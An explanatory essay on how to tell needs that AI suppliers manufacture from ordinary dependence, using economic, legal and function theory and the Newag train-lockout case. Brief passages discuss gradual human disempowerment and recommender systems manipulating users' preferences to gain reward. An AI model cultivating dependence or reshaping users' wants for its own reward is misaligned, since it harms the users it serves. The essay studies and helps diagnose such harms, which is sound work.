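# Telling manufactured need from ordinary technological dependence on AI

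## Reliance, dependence and needs that a supplier creates

A manufactured need is one that exists, or seems to exist, because of whoever supplies the remedy and gains from the resulting reliance. The idea is older than artificial intelligence, and economists and historians have used versions of it to criticise advertising and the state. It now bears on AI systems because many people use them for work, advice and companionship, and the companies that supply them gain when people keep coming back.

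Most dependence on technology arises because the technology deals with problems people already had. People were cold before there were boilers and got lost before there were maps. Telling a manufactured need from this ordinary dependence requires asking where the problem came from, what the user knows about it, and why the behaviour behind it exists.

### Four terms

Reliance means using a system for a task, whether or not the user could manage without it. A commuter who uses her phone for directions to an office she has driven to for years relies on the phone. Dependence is reliance that would be hard or impossible to end. Someone who has bought a house miles from the nearest bus stop depends on a car, even if they drive it only twice a week.

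Frequency of use is therefore a poor guide to dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, instead rates reliance and dependency by how well the user functions without the AI. A conversation rates "none" if the AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it, and "severe" if the user cannot function without it. Habitual checking and distress at losing access fall in between. A single transcript is weak evidence of what happens when access stops, because the ratings, made by a Claude model, were based only on what the user happened to mention. They came within one step of a human's ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test of agreement on a four-step scale.

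Researchers define these terms differently. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and used "dependence" to mean that a tool has become part of a routine because it is useful. They described this as usually reversible if the user decides to change. Their respondents mostly reported habits of this kind. Some consulted a language model before the documentation or a colleague, and still checked its output. Under the definitions used here, much of this is reliance. It becomes dependence once an engineer could no longer do the job, or do it in the time allowed, without the model.

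Users also define dependence differently. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 what dependence on a chatbot means, and the answers mixed constant use, wanting to save effort and handing over tasks. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing questionnaires, which rely heavily on clinical ideas of addiction. A person's claim to depend on a system is therefore weak evidence of how much they would lose by leaving it.

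Overreliance is trust that goes further than the system deserves. A driver who follows the phone's arrow past a "road closed" sign overrelies on the phone, even though they might have managed the trip without it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that the threshold is fairly clear for decisions, where overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

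In emotional support there is rarely a wrong answer to catch, so Nguyen and colleagues look for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. In 114 conversations between adults and companion chatbots, they found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. Most conversations with such behaviour therefore showed no harm, at least in the transcript.

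Reliance, dependence and overreliance all describe the user. A manufactured need is also defined by its cause, which lies with the supplier. If a mechanic loosens a coolant hose during an oil change and charges a week later to stop the leak, the mechanic has manufactured the driver's need for the repair. The driver is still acting reasonably, because the engine would overheat without the repair, the repair works, and the driver trusts the mechanic only to do what the mechanic can do.

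The leak is a created problem, meaning a real problem that the supplier has caused or made worse. If the mechanic had left the hose alone and told the driver it was about to burst, that would be an invented problem, meaning one that doesn't exist but that the supplier leads the user to believe in. A second opinion is enough to resolve an invented problem, but a driver who learns who loosened the hose still has a leak. Many cases mix real and invented problems. For example, a mechanic may find slight wear that nobody caused and falsely describe it as an emergency.

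### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

The best-known economic statement of the suspicion is *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958). Galbraith argued that in a rich society, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them too. He was challenging economists who defended growing output by pointing to the urgency of the wants it satisfied, and who took those wants as given.

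Galbraith described two ways that production creates wants. Wants spread passively through emulation, as when one household buys a new car and the neighbours then want one. Producers also create wants actively through advertising and salesmanship, on which American firms spent about 110 billion dollars in 1987, according to a later edition of his book. If production creates the wants it satisfies, producing more need not leave anyone better off. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Everyone should applaud his search for shirts, but if he had cultivated the demons himself and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons.

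Galbraith also compared economists who ignore advertising to a humanitarian who begs passers-by for money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The comparison fits advertising badly. Galbraith argued that a want cannot be very urgent if somebody has to contrive it, since a hungry man needs no advertisement for food. But a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed as urgently as anyone in town, even though the doctor caused the injury. The charge that a created need matters little therefore applies to the tastes advertisers create, but not to the injuries the doctor causes.

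Friedrich Hayek, another economist, answered in a 1961 essay, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", reprinted in the collection *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by living among others who have it. But he rejected the inference that learned wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before there was any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools set out to instil such tastes, even employing writers to do it. He argued that if a want lost its value because the supply came first, literature would have no value, and neither would most of civilisation.

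Galbraith has a partial defence. He said that wants may have frivolous or even immoral origins and still deserve satisfaction. He objected to the circularity of crediting production with satisfying wants that it created. But the literature example answers this objection too, because novels also created the want they satisfy, and few people think worse of them for it.

Hayek also objected to the word "create", because Galbraith's phrasing suggested, without quite asserting, that producers determine what people want. He agreed that every producer tries to do this, but argued that each is only one influence among many. Competitors try to influence consumers too, neighbours set examples, and consumers still choose among the offers. More relevant here, Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, though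 he thought no producer could.

Hayek was right on the main point that the social origin of a need does not by itself discredit the need. Many people who now want a language model to draft their letters did not want one in 2021, but that is no evidence that the want is trivial or that anyone planted it. The case Hayek conceded remains open. He dismissed it on the factual ground that competing influences dilute the power of any single supplier, so his dismissal is weaker in markets with less competition. His essay also leaves unanswered the example of the doctor, whose patients did not need anyone to teach them to want a hospital bed.

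### Tilly's protector and racketeer

Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), which is about the state, is more useful for cases like the doctor's. It distinguishes two senses of "protection". One is the comforting kind that a sturdy roof or a large insurance policy provides. The other is the kind a local strongman sells when he collects money from merchants to spare them damage he himself threatens to do. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector supplies a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears.

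Tilly then applied the definition to governments. A government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or are consequences of its own activities. These two conditions correspond to the invented problem and the created problem. A ruler who warns of an invasion that no neighbour is planning has invented a threat, and one who provokes the neighbour and then raises taxes for defence has created one.

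The words "to the extent" matter because a supplier may create some threats and protect against others. Tilly remarked that a neighbourhood mobster may be a brothel's best guarantee against the police. He is then a racketeer with regard to his own threats but a protector against the police, so each threat has to be judged separately. The same is true of each fault when a software company repairs some that it introduced and many that it did not.

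A supplier can profit from a need whether or not it created that need. Tilly borrowed an account of a ruler's gains from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who can hold off enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds, and who collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, keeps 25 million as "tribute". But a prince who faces real invaders, and did nothing to bring them, could keep the same sum by overcharging for genuine protection. A supplier's gain is part of what makes a need manufactured and a reason to look into where the danger came from, but it does not show that the supplier created the danger.

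Tilly's definition also does not require a plan. He argued that European rulers fought wars to check their rivals, taxed and borrowed to pay for the wars, and ended up with national states they had neither intended nor foreseen. He described his essay as an argument with few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", but the distinction between protector and racketeer does not depend on whether the history is right.

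### Why the distinction matters for AI

People can become unable to do without AI in two ways. In one, an AI system or its supplier makes itself indispensable by causing crises that only it can resolve. In the other, nobody causes a crisis, but people hand over one task after another because the system does it well or cheaply, until they can no longer take the tasks back. The two may look alike from the outside, since users cannot leave in either case, but they call for different responses. Somebody who suspects an engineered crisis should look for its cause and stop it. In the gradual case, an investigator may find no culprit, and exposing the mechanism would leave people as dependent as before.

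In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could gradually lose power across whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. Ordinary consumers can buy coffee, for example, because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. If AI does that work instead, people lose those wages, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say.

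Competition drives the change, because firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop investing in it, which makes the takeover more likely. When people lose influence in one sphere, they also become less able to protect it in others, because economic power can be used to influence policy and opinion. In this account, humans eventually can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, even though no AI system ever made a coordinated attempt to take power.

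*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar process in individuals, which it calls "enfeeblement". Each act of delegation is sensible on its own, but skill and confidence shrink a little each time, and the next delegation becomes easier to justify. Whether this amounts to dependence is determined by how hard it is to go back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about organisations, which may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still have no workable alternative to it. The paper also lists things that make going back easier, including independent fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work.

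The society-wide argument is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody would halt this progress because pressure in each sphere undermines resistance in the others, but this is a conjecture about institutions that have never faced such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the broader social effects of eroded individual autonomy highly speculative and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring them.

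Even when dependence on AI grows gradually, suppliers have an interest in it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of their gains on swaying governments and public opinion in favour of replacement. Suppose such a company persuaded a city to close an advice office that competed with the company's chatbot. Residents would have needed advice anyway, but the company would be partly responsible for leaving them nowhere else to get it.

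## Three tests for telling a manufactured need from an ordinary one

Whether a supplier created a need has no single answer in cases like the advice office, where it did in one respect but not in another. Three narrower tests are more useful. The counterfactual test compares the need with what it would have been without the system. The disclosure test checks whether users would still rely on the system if they knew the alternatives and the cause of the problem. The origin test concerns why the behaviour behind the problem exists. Somebody may have intended the reliance, training or the market may have rewarded it, or it may be a by-product of something else.

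### The counterfactual test

Suppose a factory's machines run on one company's control software, and the same company sells the repairs. The manufactured share of the factory's need for repairs is

manufactured share = (need with the system − need at the baseline) / need with the system

where the baseline is the situation used for comparison. To take some invented figures, the factory needs 100 repairs a year with the software and would need 60 with no such software, so the share is (100 − 60) / 100, or 40%. But it would need 85 with an honest version of the software, meaning the same product from a supplier that gained nothing from breakdowns. Against that baseline the share is only 15%.

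Both figures are correct. The difference of 25 repairs comes from the extra sensors and valves that any software of this kind requires, and nobody planted those faults. A manager deciding whether to buy the software should use the 40%, since the factory will pay for the extra repairs whoever is to blame. Someone who suspects the supplier of creating work for itself should use the 15%.

Manufactured need should be measured against a version of the product that works properly. If the baseline is no product, many ordinary products look bad, because nobody needs toner without a printer or petrol without an engine, and the whole need for both would count as manufactured. But a printer that reports its toner levels accurately still uses toner. If it would use 80 cartridges where a printer that reports them empty too early uses 100, the objectionable share of the need is 20%.

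The honest version of the product is hypothetical, so someone has to estimate how many repairs it would need. The supplier will say that any decent product would need 97 of the 100 repairs, and its critics will say 70. Comparisons with earlier versions of the product, and with products from firms that do not sell repairs, can narrow the range. If the evidence puts the honest baseline between 80 and 95, the manufactured share is between 5% and 20%, and it is better to report that range than a single number.

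Where a supplier could have invented a problem, the investigator should count what people bought or did. Suppose that 10 of the factory's 100 repairs fixed nothing, because the software had reported faults that did not exist. Counting repairs still gives a share of 15%. Counting real faults gives 90 with the software and 85 with the honest version, a share of under 6%, which makes the supplier look better for having lied.

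The result is also a net figure. The software might cause 35 extra faults a year and prevent 20 others, and still add the same 15. Each kind of fault therefore needs its own calculation, like each threat in Tilly's account of protection. The share can be negative. If the factory would have needed 130 repairs without the software, the share is −30%, which means the supplier has reduced the need it serves.

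Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the "attributable fraction", to estimate how much of a disease among exposed people is due to the exposure. In both uses, the result describes only the group, so the manager looking at one broken pump cannot tell whether it is among the 15.

The best way to find the baseline is to give similar users different versions at random and count their problems. Investigators can rarely do this from outside the company, so they compare customers with everyone else, which can mislead badly. Factories with old machines may buy the software because they expect breakdowns, so customers could have more breakdowns than other factories even if the software causes none. Switching the system off is also misleading, because it measures dependence. A factory that dismissed its mechanics after buying the software would be in serious trouble if the supplier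 vanished. The right comparison is with a factory that never bought the software and kept its mechanics.

The problem is harder when another supplier would have caused the same trouble. Suppose a mechanic loosens a driver's coolant hose, and the garage across the road would have done the same if she had gone there. If the other garage is the baseline, none of her need for a repair counts as manufactured. Each garage can then excuse itself by pointing to the other, even though one of them loosened the hose.

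One remedy is to trace what actually happened to this car, since what a rival would have done does not change who loosened the hoses. Another is to choose a baseline in which neither garage loosens hoses, which is better when competition has spread a practice through a whole industry. If every maker's software causes 15 extra repairs in 100, comparing makers shows no difference, while comparing them with an honest industry shows the 15%. Customers can still learn from comparing makers that switching will not help.

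### How large a contribution must be

Lawyers have long dealt with people who help cause an emergency and then profit from it or plead it as an excuse. Their rules suggest what to do about the manufactured share of a need once someone has estimated it.

Salvage is the rescue of ships and cargo from danger at sea. Under a 1910 treaty, the principle was "no cure, no pay", so a rescuer, or salvor, who prevented an oil spill but lost the ship earned nothing. A 1989 treaty, in force since 1996, replaced it. *International Convention on Salvage*, the International Maritime Organization's summary of the newer treaty, gives this payment problem as the main reason for the change.

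Under its Article 18, a salvor can lose all or part of the payment "to the extent that the salvage operations have become necessary or more difficult" through the salvor's own fault or neglect. This covers a salvor who causes the danger and one who makes an existing danger worse. The loss is proportionate to the effect of the fault. If a tug's crew carelessly damage a drifting ship's rudder and double the work of towing it, they can lose the extra pay and keep the rest. Fraud or other dishonest conduct is a separate ground, so a salvor can lose money without having meant any harm.

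International law treats states more bluntly. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, lets a state plead necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation if breaking it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Article 25(2)(b) rules out the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The clause lacks the words "to the extent", so a contribution either defeats the plea entirely or does not affect it. Read literally, the clause would defeat almost every plea about an economic crisis, since governments always have some influence on their own economies. Lawyers therefore take "contributed" to mean a substantial contribution, not an incidental one.

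Two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about whether Argentina had made such a contribution to its own crisis. By the end of 2001, almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and nearly half the population lived in poverty. An emergency law then ended the practice of setting gas tariffs in US dollars. CMS and LG&E, two American energy companies with shares in Argentine gas firms, brought separate claims under an investment treaty.

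The CMS tribunal ruled in 2005 that the crisis had both foreign and domestic causes, but that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially. It also thought that Argentina could have responded in other ways. It rejected the plea of necessity and awarded CMS 133 million dollars. The tribunal that heard LG&E's claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, found "no serious evidence" that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. It excused Argentina from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and left the investors to bear their losses from those months.

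The two decisions conflict less directly than their outcomes suggest, because the LG&E tribunal relied mainly on a treaty clause about public order and essential security and treated Article 25 only as support. But their findings on whether the state contributed to the crisis do conflict, partly because the tribunals approached the question differently. The CMS tribunal looked back over two decades of policy, whereas the LG&E tribunal pointed to the government's efforts to slow the crisis once it began. The LG&E tribunal also faulted the investors for not proving that the state had contributed. Normally a state that pleads an excuse has to prove it, partly because it is often the only party that knows the facts.

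Both differences matter for software. A supplier may deal with every breakdown promptly even though its own design choice, made years earlier, causes them. The supplier also usually holds the fault logs, so if customers must prove its contribution, it can win by withholding them. The salvage rule is the better model for most suppliers, because they cause some of the problems they fix and only find the others. On the factory's figures, the rule would put payment for 15 repairs at risk, without any argument over whether 15% is substantial.

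### The disclosure test

To run the disclosure test, an investigator tells users about the alternatives and the cause of the problem, and sees whether their behavior changes. Ideally the investigator tells a random half of them and compares the two halves. A simpler version is to ask people who already know the facts, such as the supplier's engineers, what they use at home.

A supplier knowing more than its customers does not by itself show that their need is manufactured. Engineers who run a power grid know far more about it than the people who use the electricity, and a firm that makes insulin knows more about it than a patient with diabetes. The patient would still take insulin if she had read every published trial. People hire specialists because of such gaps in knowledge.

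One test is whether the supplier takes advantage of knowing more than its customers to hide alternatives or the cause of their need. Suppose a power company discovers that surges on its own lines are burning out customers' fridges, and starts selling surge protectors without mentioning the surges. Customers who found out would demand that it repair the lines. Or suppose a pharmacist knows of an equally good medicine at a fifth of the price and tells patients that there is no substitute. In both cases, customers would rely on the product less if they knew what the seller knows.

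Secrecy can have innocent reasons. A power company, for example, does not publish a list of the substations whose loss would black out a city. It helps to look at the pattern of what a supplier withholds. A company that withholds only the information that would lead customers to leave is probably protecting its sales.

The test works best on invented problems, because users stop relying on the supplier once they learn the problem isn't real, and less well on created problems, which remain after users discover the cause. An investigator should therefore ask separately whether users would still want the remedy and whether they would still want it from this supplier. The driver whose mechanic loosened the hose will still want it tightened, but she will take the car to someone else. If there is no other garage within fifty miles, she may go back to the same mechanic even though she knows what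 he did, so continued reliance after disclosure is poor evidence of a supplier's innocence when customers have no alternative.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction. Someone who reads a long leaflet of rare side effects may stop taking a medicine they need, so their reliance ends even though nobody manufactured the need. The relevant user is therefore one who has understood the facts, not merely received them. For credence goods, where buyers cannot tell even afterwards whether they needed what they bought, the investigator may not know the facts either.

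People often keep a want after learning where it came from, as Hayek did with his taste for Jane Austen. That is harmless with novels, but less so with a system that changes what its users want in its own favour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses the worry that recommender systems nudge people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. A user nudged in this way might learn how this happened and keep clicking, since the views are now their own. We would need to ask the user as they were before the change, and old records of what they liked are a rough substitute at best.

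### The origin test

In his 1973 article "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to say what a thing is for without assuming that anybody had a purpose in mind. He argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is not. The account covers both conscious design and natural selection, since in each case a thing is there because of what it does. Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article "decisively re-oriented" the debate, and much of the later work refined Wright's idea.

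To identify a manufactured need, we have to explain the behaviour that creates the problem. Suppose the factory's software keeps reporting sound pumps as worn. If someone set the warning threshold low to sell pumps, the behaviour is intentional. If the company tried dozens of thresholds and kept whichever earned the most, without asking why, the behaviour is a result of selection. If the engineers set the threshold low because a burst pump can injure someone, the extra sales are a by-product and don't explain why the threshold is low.

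In Wright's sense, the function of the low threshold is to bring in sales if someone set it low for that purpose or if it persisted because it brought in sales, but not if the sales are only a by-product.

The reason for a behaviour can change over time. A bug may begin as an accident and go unfixed for years because it brings in revenue. If a manager notices the revenue and decides to leave the bug alone, it is now intentional, even though nobody planted it. An investigator has to ask why the behaviour is still there as well as how it began.

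But a feature can persist without having been selected. The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected to Wright with the example of a leaking hose in a laboratory. The leak persists because the gas it releases knocks out the scientist before he can fix it, but nobody would call releasing gas its function. A software fault that happens to disable error reports can survive in the same way without making anyone money. Selection requires a process, such as training, competition between firms or a product team's experiments, that compares alternatives and keeps the profitable ones.

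### Cutting the benefit

*Discovering Agents* suggests a practical check, although the paper is about recognising agents, not reliance. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

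The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start going left.

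Now suppose the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. Both choices then give the same chance of cheese, so the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues use cuts like this to separate behaviour that adapts for the sake of its effects from behaviour that varies for other reasons.

The equivalent test for a supplier is to cut the link between the behaviour and its benefit, then see whether the behaviour changes. The factory could move to a flat annual fee, so that the software company earns nothing from additional repairs. If false warnings about pumps drop at once, somebody or something is tracking the money, which points to intent. If they drop only after the company retrains or redesigns the software under the new fee, that points to selection. If they never drop, the additional sales were probably a by-product.

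Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example shows why the test should wait until after retraining. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat already on the wall would work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. By their definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, because the learned behaviour is fixed once training ends and would change only if someone retrained the system. A finished product that does not react to the flat fee has therefore not passed the test, because the pressure that shaped it may have ended with training.

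The check is less reliable for telling intent from selection than for telling either from a by-product. If a programmer deliberately plants a false warning and then leaves the company, the warning won't change when the fee does until someone rewrites the code. Automated experiments can shift a threshold within hours, which looks like a person's decision even though nobody made one. To find out whether anyone intended the result, an investigator will usually need other evidence, such as internal messages or design documents.

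The check can also clear a supplier that did manufacture the need, because its false warnings may continue under a flat fee. A sales team that has not heard about the new fee will carry on as before. Repairs may still bring some other benefit, such as data or a chance to sell upgrades. Or the company may find it cheaper to leave the false warnings in place than to remove them.

Designers can easily think they have cut the link between a system's influence on people and its reward when another link remains. One proposal for making recommender systems safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks. The predictions then depend on how people react to recommendations, so a recommender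 trained on them would still adapt to how it influences people.

The answer also depends on what the investigator measures. Kenton and colleagues show that if the model omits the true goal, their method will label one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. Someone who records clicks but not revenue may conclude that a company wants clicks for their own sake. The method also treats agents that share a goal as one agent. If a product team and its software both do better when customers return, the method cannot separate the team's decisions from the software's, which limits its use for assigning blame.

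Outsiders can seldom change a company's fees or retrain its models, but they can draw a diagram of what affects what. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. If no path in the diagram runs from the system's actions through the user's reliance to its reward, the reliance cannot be such a goal. If there is a path, the reliance could be such a goal, but the diagram can't prove that it is. Ruling the goal out also requires a diagram with no missing arrows, as the recommender case shows.

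### Whether a manufactured need requires intent

People disagree about whether a need counts as manufactured if nobody meant to create it. The best argument for requiring intent is that the term is an accusation, and blame depends on what somebody chose. A supplier who never chose to create a need can fairly object to being classed with a mechanic who loosens hoses to get repair work. Without the requirement, a clinic whose careful screening leads to more follow-up scans starts to look dishonest, and honest suppliers may withdraw useful products to protect their reputations. Intent also helps predict what a supplier will do next, since a mechanic who wants the repair work will loosen something else if inspectors start checking hoses.

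A pattern that training or the market has selected costs the customer as much as one that somebody planned. The factory pays for 15 unnecessary repairs either way. Requiring intent would also reward ignorance, because a company could tell its software to maximise repair revenue, never ask how it does so, and truthfully say that nobody planned anything. Tilly did not require a plan before calling a government a racketeer, and under Article 18 a salvor can lose payment for neglect alone.

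A better reason than equal harm for grouping selection with intent is that the pattern exists because reliance is profitable. By-products can harm customers just as much as selected patterns do, so harm cannot justify the grouping. The point about the mechanic then applies to selection too. If a company deletes one false warning but keeps training the software to maximise repair revenue, the software is likely to develop another. When the extra sales are a by-product, nothing pushes the behaviour to return once engineers find a safe way to remove it.

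That favours treating patterns selected by training as manufactured needs and considering intent only when assigning blame. The two questions are also closer in practice than the dispute suggests, because companies rarely stay unaware of what their training rewards. If customers show a company that its training rewards false warnings and it keeps training the same way, it can no longer say that nobody chose those warnings.

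## Two deliberate designs: the Newag trains and the PC Health Check scan

Intent is hard to prove when the only evidence is in people's minds or a company's internal messages. Conventional software can make it easier to prove, because a programmer has to write down the exact conditions under which a machine will stop or a warning will appear, and an analyst who obtains the program can read them.

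Two cases that do not involve AI show how much such evidence can establish. In Poland, analysts reported finding instructions in passenger trains' software that stopped the trains from running after rival workshops had serviced them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that companies used a free computer check-up to sell repairs by reporting signs of malware that the scan had not found. Both accounts are unusually detailed, but they are still allegations, because the train manufacturer denies the charge and the companies behind the check-up settled without admitting theirs.

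### Trains that would not start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. The trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and their warranty had run out by then, so in 2021 the railway invited bids for the work. SPS, an independent workshop, won with a bid of about 5.5 million dollars for all eleven. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), Newag had asked for about 750,000 dollars more.

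SPS took the first train apart, sent the components to their makers for checks, and reassembled it using a manual of some 20,000 pages. In spring 2022 the computer showed that the train was ready to run, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors. The same happened with a second train. Another workshop, in Szczecin, serviced an Impuls and could not start it either. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual did not mention one. SPS faced penalties of more than 1,000 dollars for each day a train stood in its workshop. Someone at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions.

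The analysts had no documentation for the train's computer and no official way of copying its software. They found a debugging interface and used it to download the memory byte by byte, both from working trains and from trains that should have worked but didn't. Comparing the copies was slow because almost every train had a different version of the software, but the analysts found certain stored values that were set in one train and zero in another. They could test these values with a computer on a desk, which would run for a while before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. That gave them enough time to change the values and see whether the computer would power the inverters.

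By then the railway had lost patience and was about to end its contract with SPS. On the morning its representatives were due at the workshop, one of the analysts brought a reconfigured computer and connected it to a blocked train. The train didn't start because the analysts had forgotten one value. They corrected it and had the train running at 8:42, less than an hour before the visitors arrived. Redford, q3k and MrTick, who spoke under their online names, date the first unlocking to August 2022 in their talk *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*.

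The comparison showed only that blocked trains differed from working ones. The analysts then changed the values and started the train. Nobody had touched the motors or the inverters in between, so the values had been keeping it from moving. Investigators rarely get to test the same machine in the same shed before and after removing the suspected cause.

The details of the analysts' changes later mattered in court. *Newag admits*, by the security specialist Michał Woźniak, explains that the controllers keep the program in one kind of memory and settings in another, much as a home router does. The analysts changed only settings. Changing the program would have required a new certification before the train could legally return to public tracks.

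### The conditions in the code

The analysts then spent months working out what had set those values. They reported several conditions, some of which are stronger evidence of intent than others.

Some trains locked after standing still for more than 21 days. This is the weakest evidence, because a train may stand for weeks in storage as well as during an overhaul, and a careful engineer might want it inspected before it moves again. That engineer would presumably also have put the inspection in the manual and made the display show why the train would not move.

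Other versions of the software checked the train's location. One condition covered latitudes from 53.13845 to 53.13882 and longitudes from 17.99011 to 17.99837, a strip about 40 metres by 550 beside the main railway station in Bydgoszcz, on a site belonging to Pesa, a competing manufacturer. Other coordinates marked more workshops able to service the trains. A train that spent at least ten days in one of these areas would no longer run. The list included one of Newag's own workshops, but the lock worked there only if an extra setting was on, which BadCyber presumes was for testing.

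These coordinates are hard to explain innocently. If a manufacturer sincerely believed that other workshops did dangerous work and wanted to keep the trains they serviced off the tracks, it would have every reason to tell the railway, which is legally responsible for running safe trains and had paid for the overhaul.

The analysts also found a lock that engaged when the software detected a replacement component by its serial number, and an instruction in one train to "break down" after a million kilometres. Pressing a sequence of buttons in the cab could undo the lockout. After the media reported that an Impuls was running again, a software update removed the sequence.

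One train reported a compressor failure on 21 November 2022, when it was not in a workshop at all. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. In the code, the analysts found that the train would report this failure if

day ≥ 21 and month ≥ 11 and year ≥ 2021.

The train was due for servicing in November 2021. Whoever wrote the rule seems to have meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards" but compared the day, the month and the year separately. The train went into the workshop early and came back into service in January 2022. The rule did not apply then, because the month was 1, but it applied again ten months later.

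Because of this mistake, anyone with access to the train in late November could test the analysts' claim without reading the code. If the analysts read the rule correctly, the train should stop from 21 to 30 November, recover on 1 December, stop again on 21 December and recover on New Year's Day. Woźniak reports exactly these dates for train 31WE-015. The analysts left it unrepaired because its lock depends on the calendar and not on a stored setting, so they would have had to alter the program.

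The analysts examined the software of 29 trains and found functions that the official instructions don't mention in 24. That count includes every kind of undocumented function, not only locks, so at most 24 of the trains had locks.

### Newag's answers

Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish Rail Safe?", 2025) denies that the company ever installed anything meant to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. Its best argument is that Newag had little motive to do so. Maintenance brings in only about 5% of the company's business. Newag depends on selling new trains, and every breakdown damages the reputation for reliability that sells them.

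That argument assumes customers would blame the manufacturer for the breakdowns, but when a train fails just after a competitor has worked on it, the competitor looks incompetent. A 5% share of business is also a poor guide to profit. In a follow-up talk from December 2024, *We've not been trained for this*, Redford, q3k and MrTick report that train operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, a job that took the company ten minutes.

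Newag also blames missing licences. It says an overhaul at this level requires access to the control software as well as the manual, that the railway never bought a licence for that software, and that SPS never asked for one. BadCyber says Newag refused to help, but Newag lists letters in which it offered the railway a diagnosis and asked SPS to send a train to Newag's plant. A missing licence could explain why SPS could not find the fault, but it does not explain why a train that ran before the overhaul would not run after it, or why the train's position should matter.

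According to Railway Technology, Newag's president, Zbigniew Konieczek, offered a third explanation, suggesting that competitors had interfered with the trains' software. Dragon Sector replied that all the trains still ran on the original program. The timing also counts against Newag's suggestion, because SPS hired the analysts only after its trains had stopped. In Newag's own chronology, two trains, numbers 019 and 029, developed faults before the railway sent them for the overhaul.

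Newag later undercut the suggestion in its copyright suit, which Woźniak quotes as stating that Dragon Sector's work involved installing "no modified Software". By Newag's own account, the analysts did not write the locks. The statement doesn't rule out that some unknown party altered the trains earlier, but that party would have needed access to the trains of several operators across Poland and would have had to target Newag's competitors.

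One of Newag's complaints may also count against it. The company argues that the hackers must have known they were infringing its copyright because the train's display warned them. Woźniak infers that the warning appeared when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, the same period used in the lock. The displays and controllers run on separate systems, so both systems would have contained the same limit. When he asked what triggered the warning, Newag's spokesperson replied that the company did not know because it was not the author. Woźniak's inference rests on partial information, but Newag has not offered another explanation for the warning.

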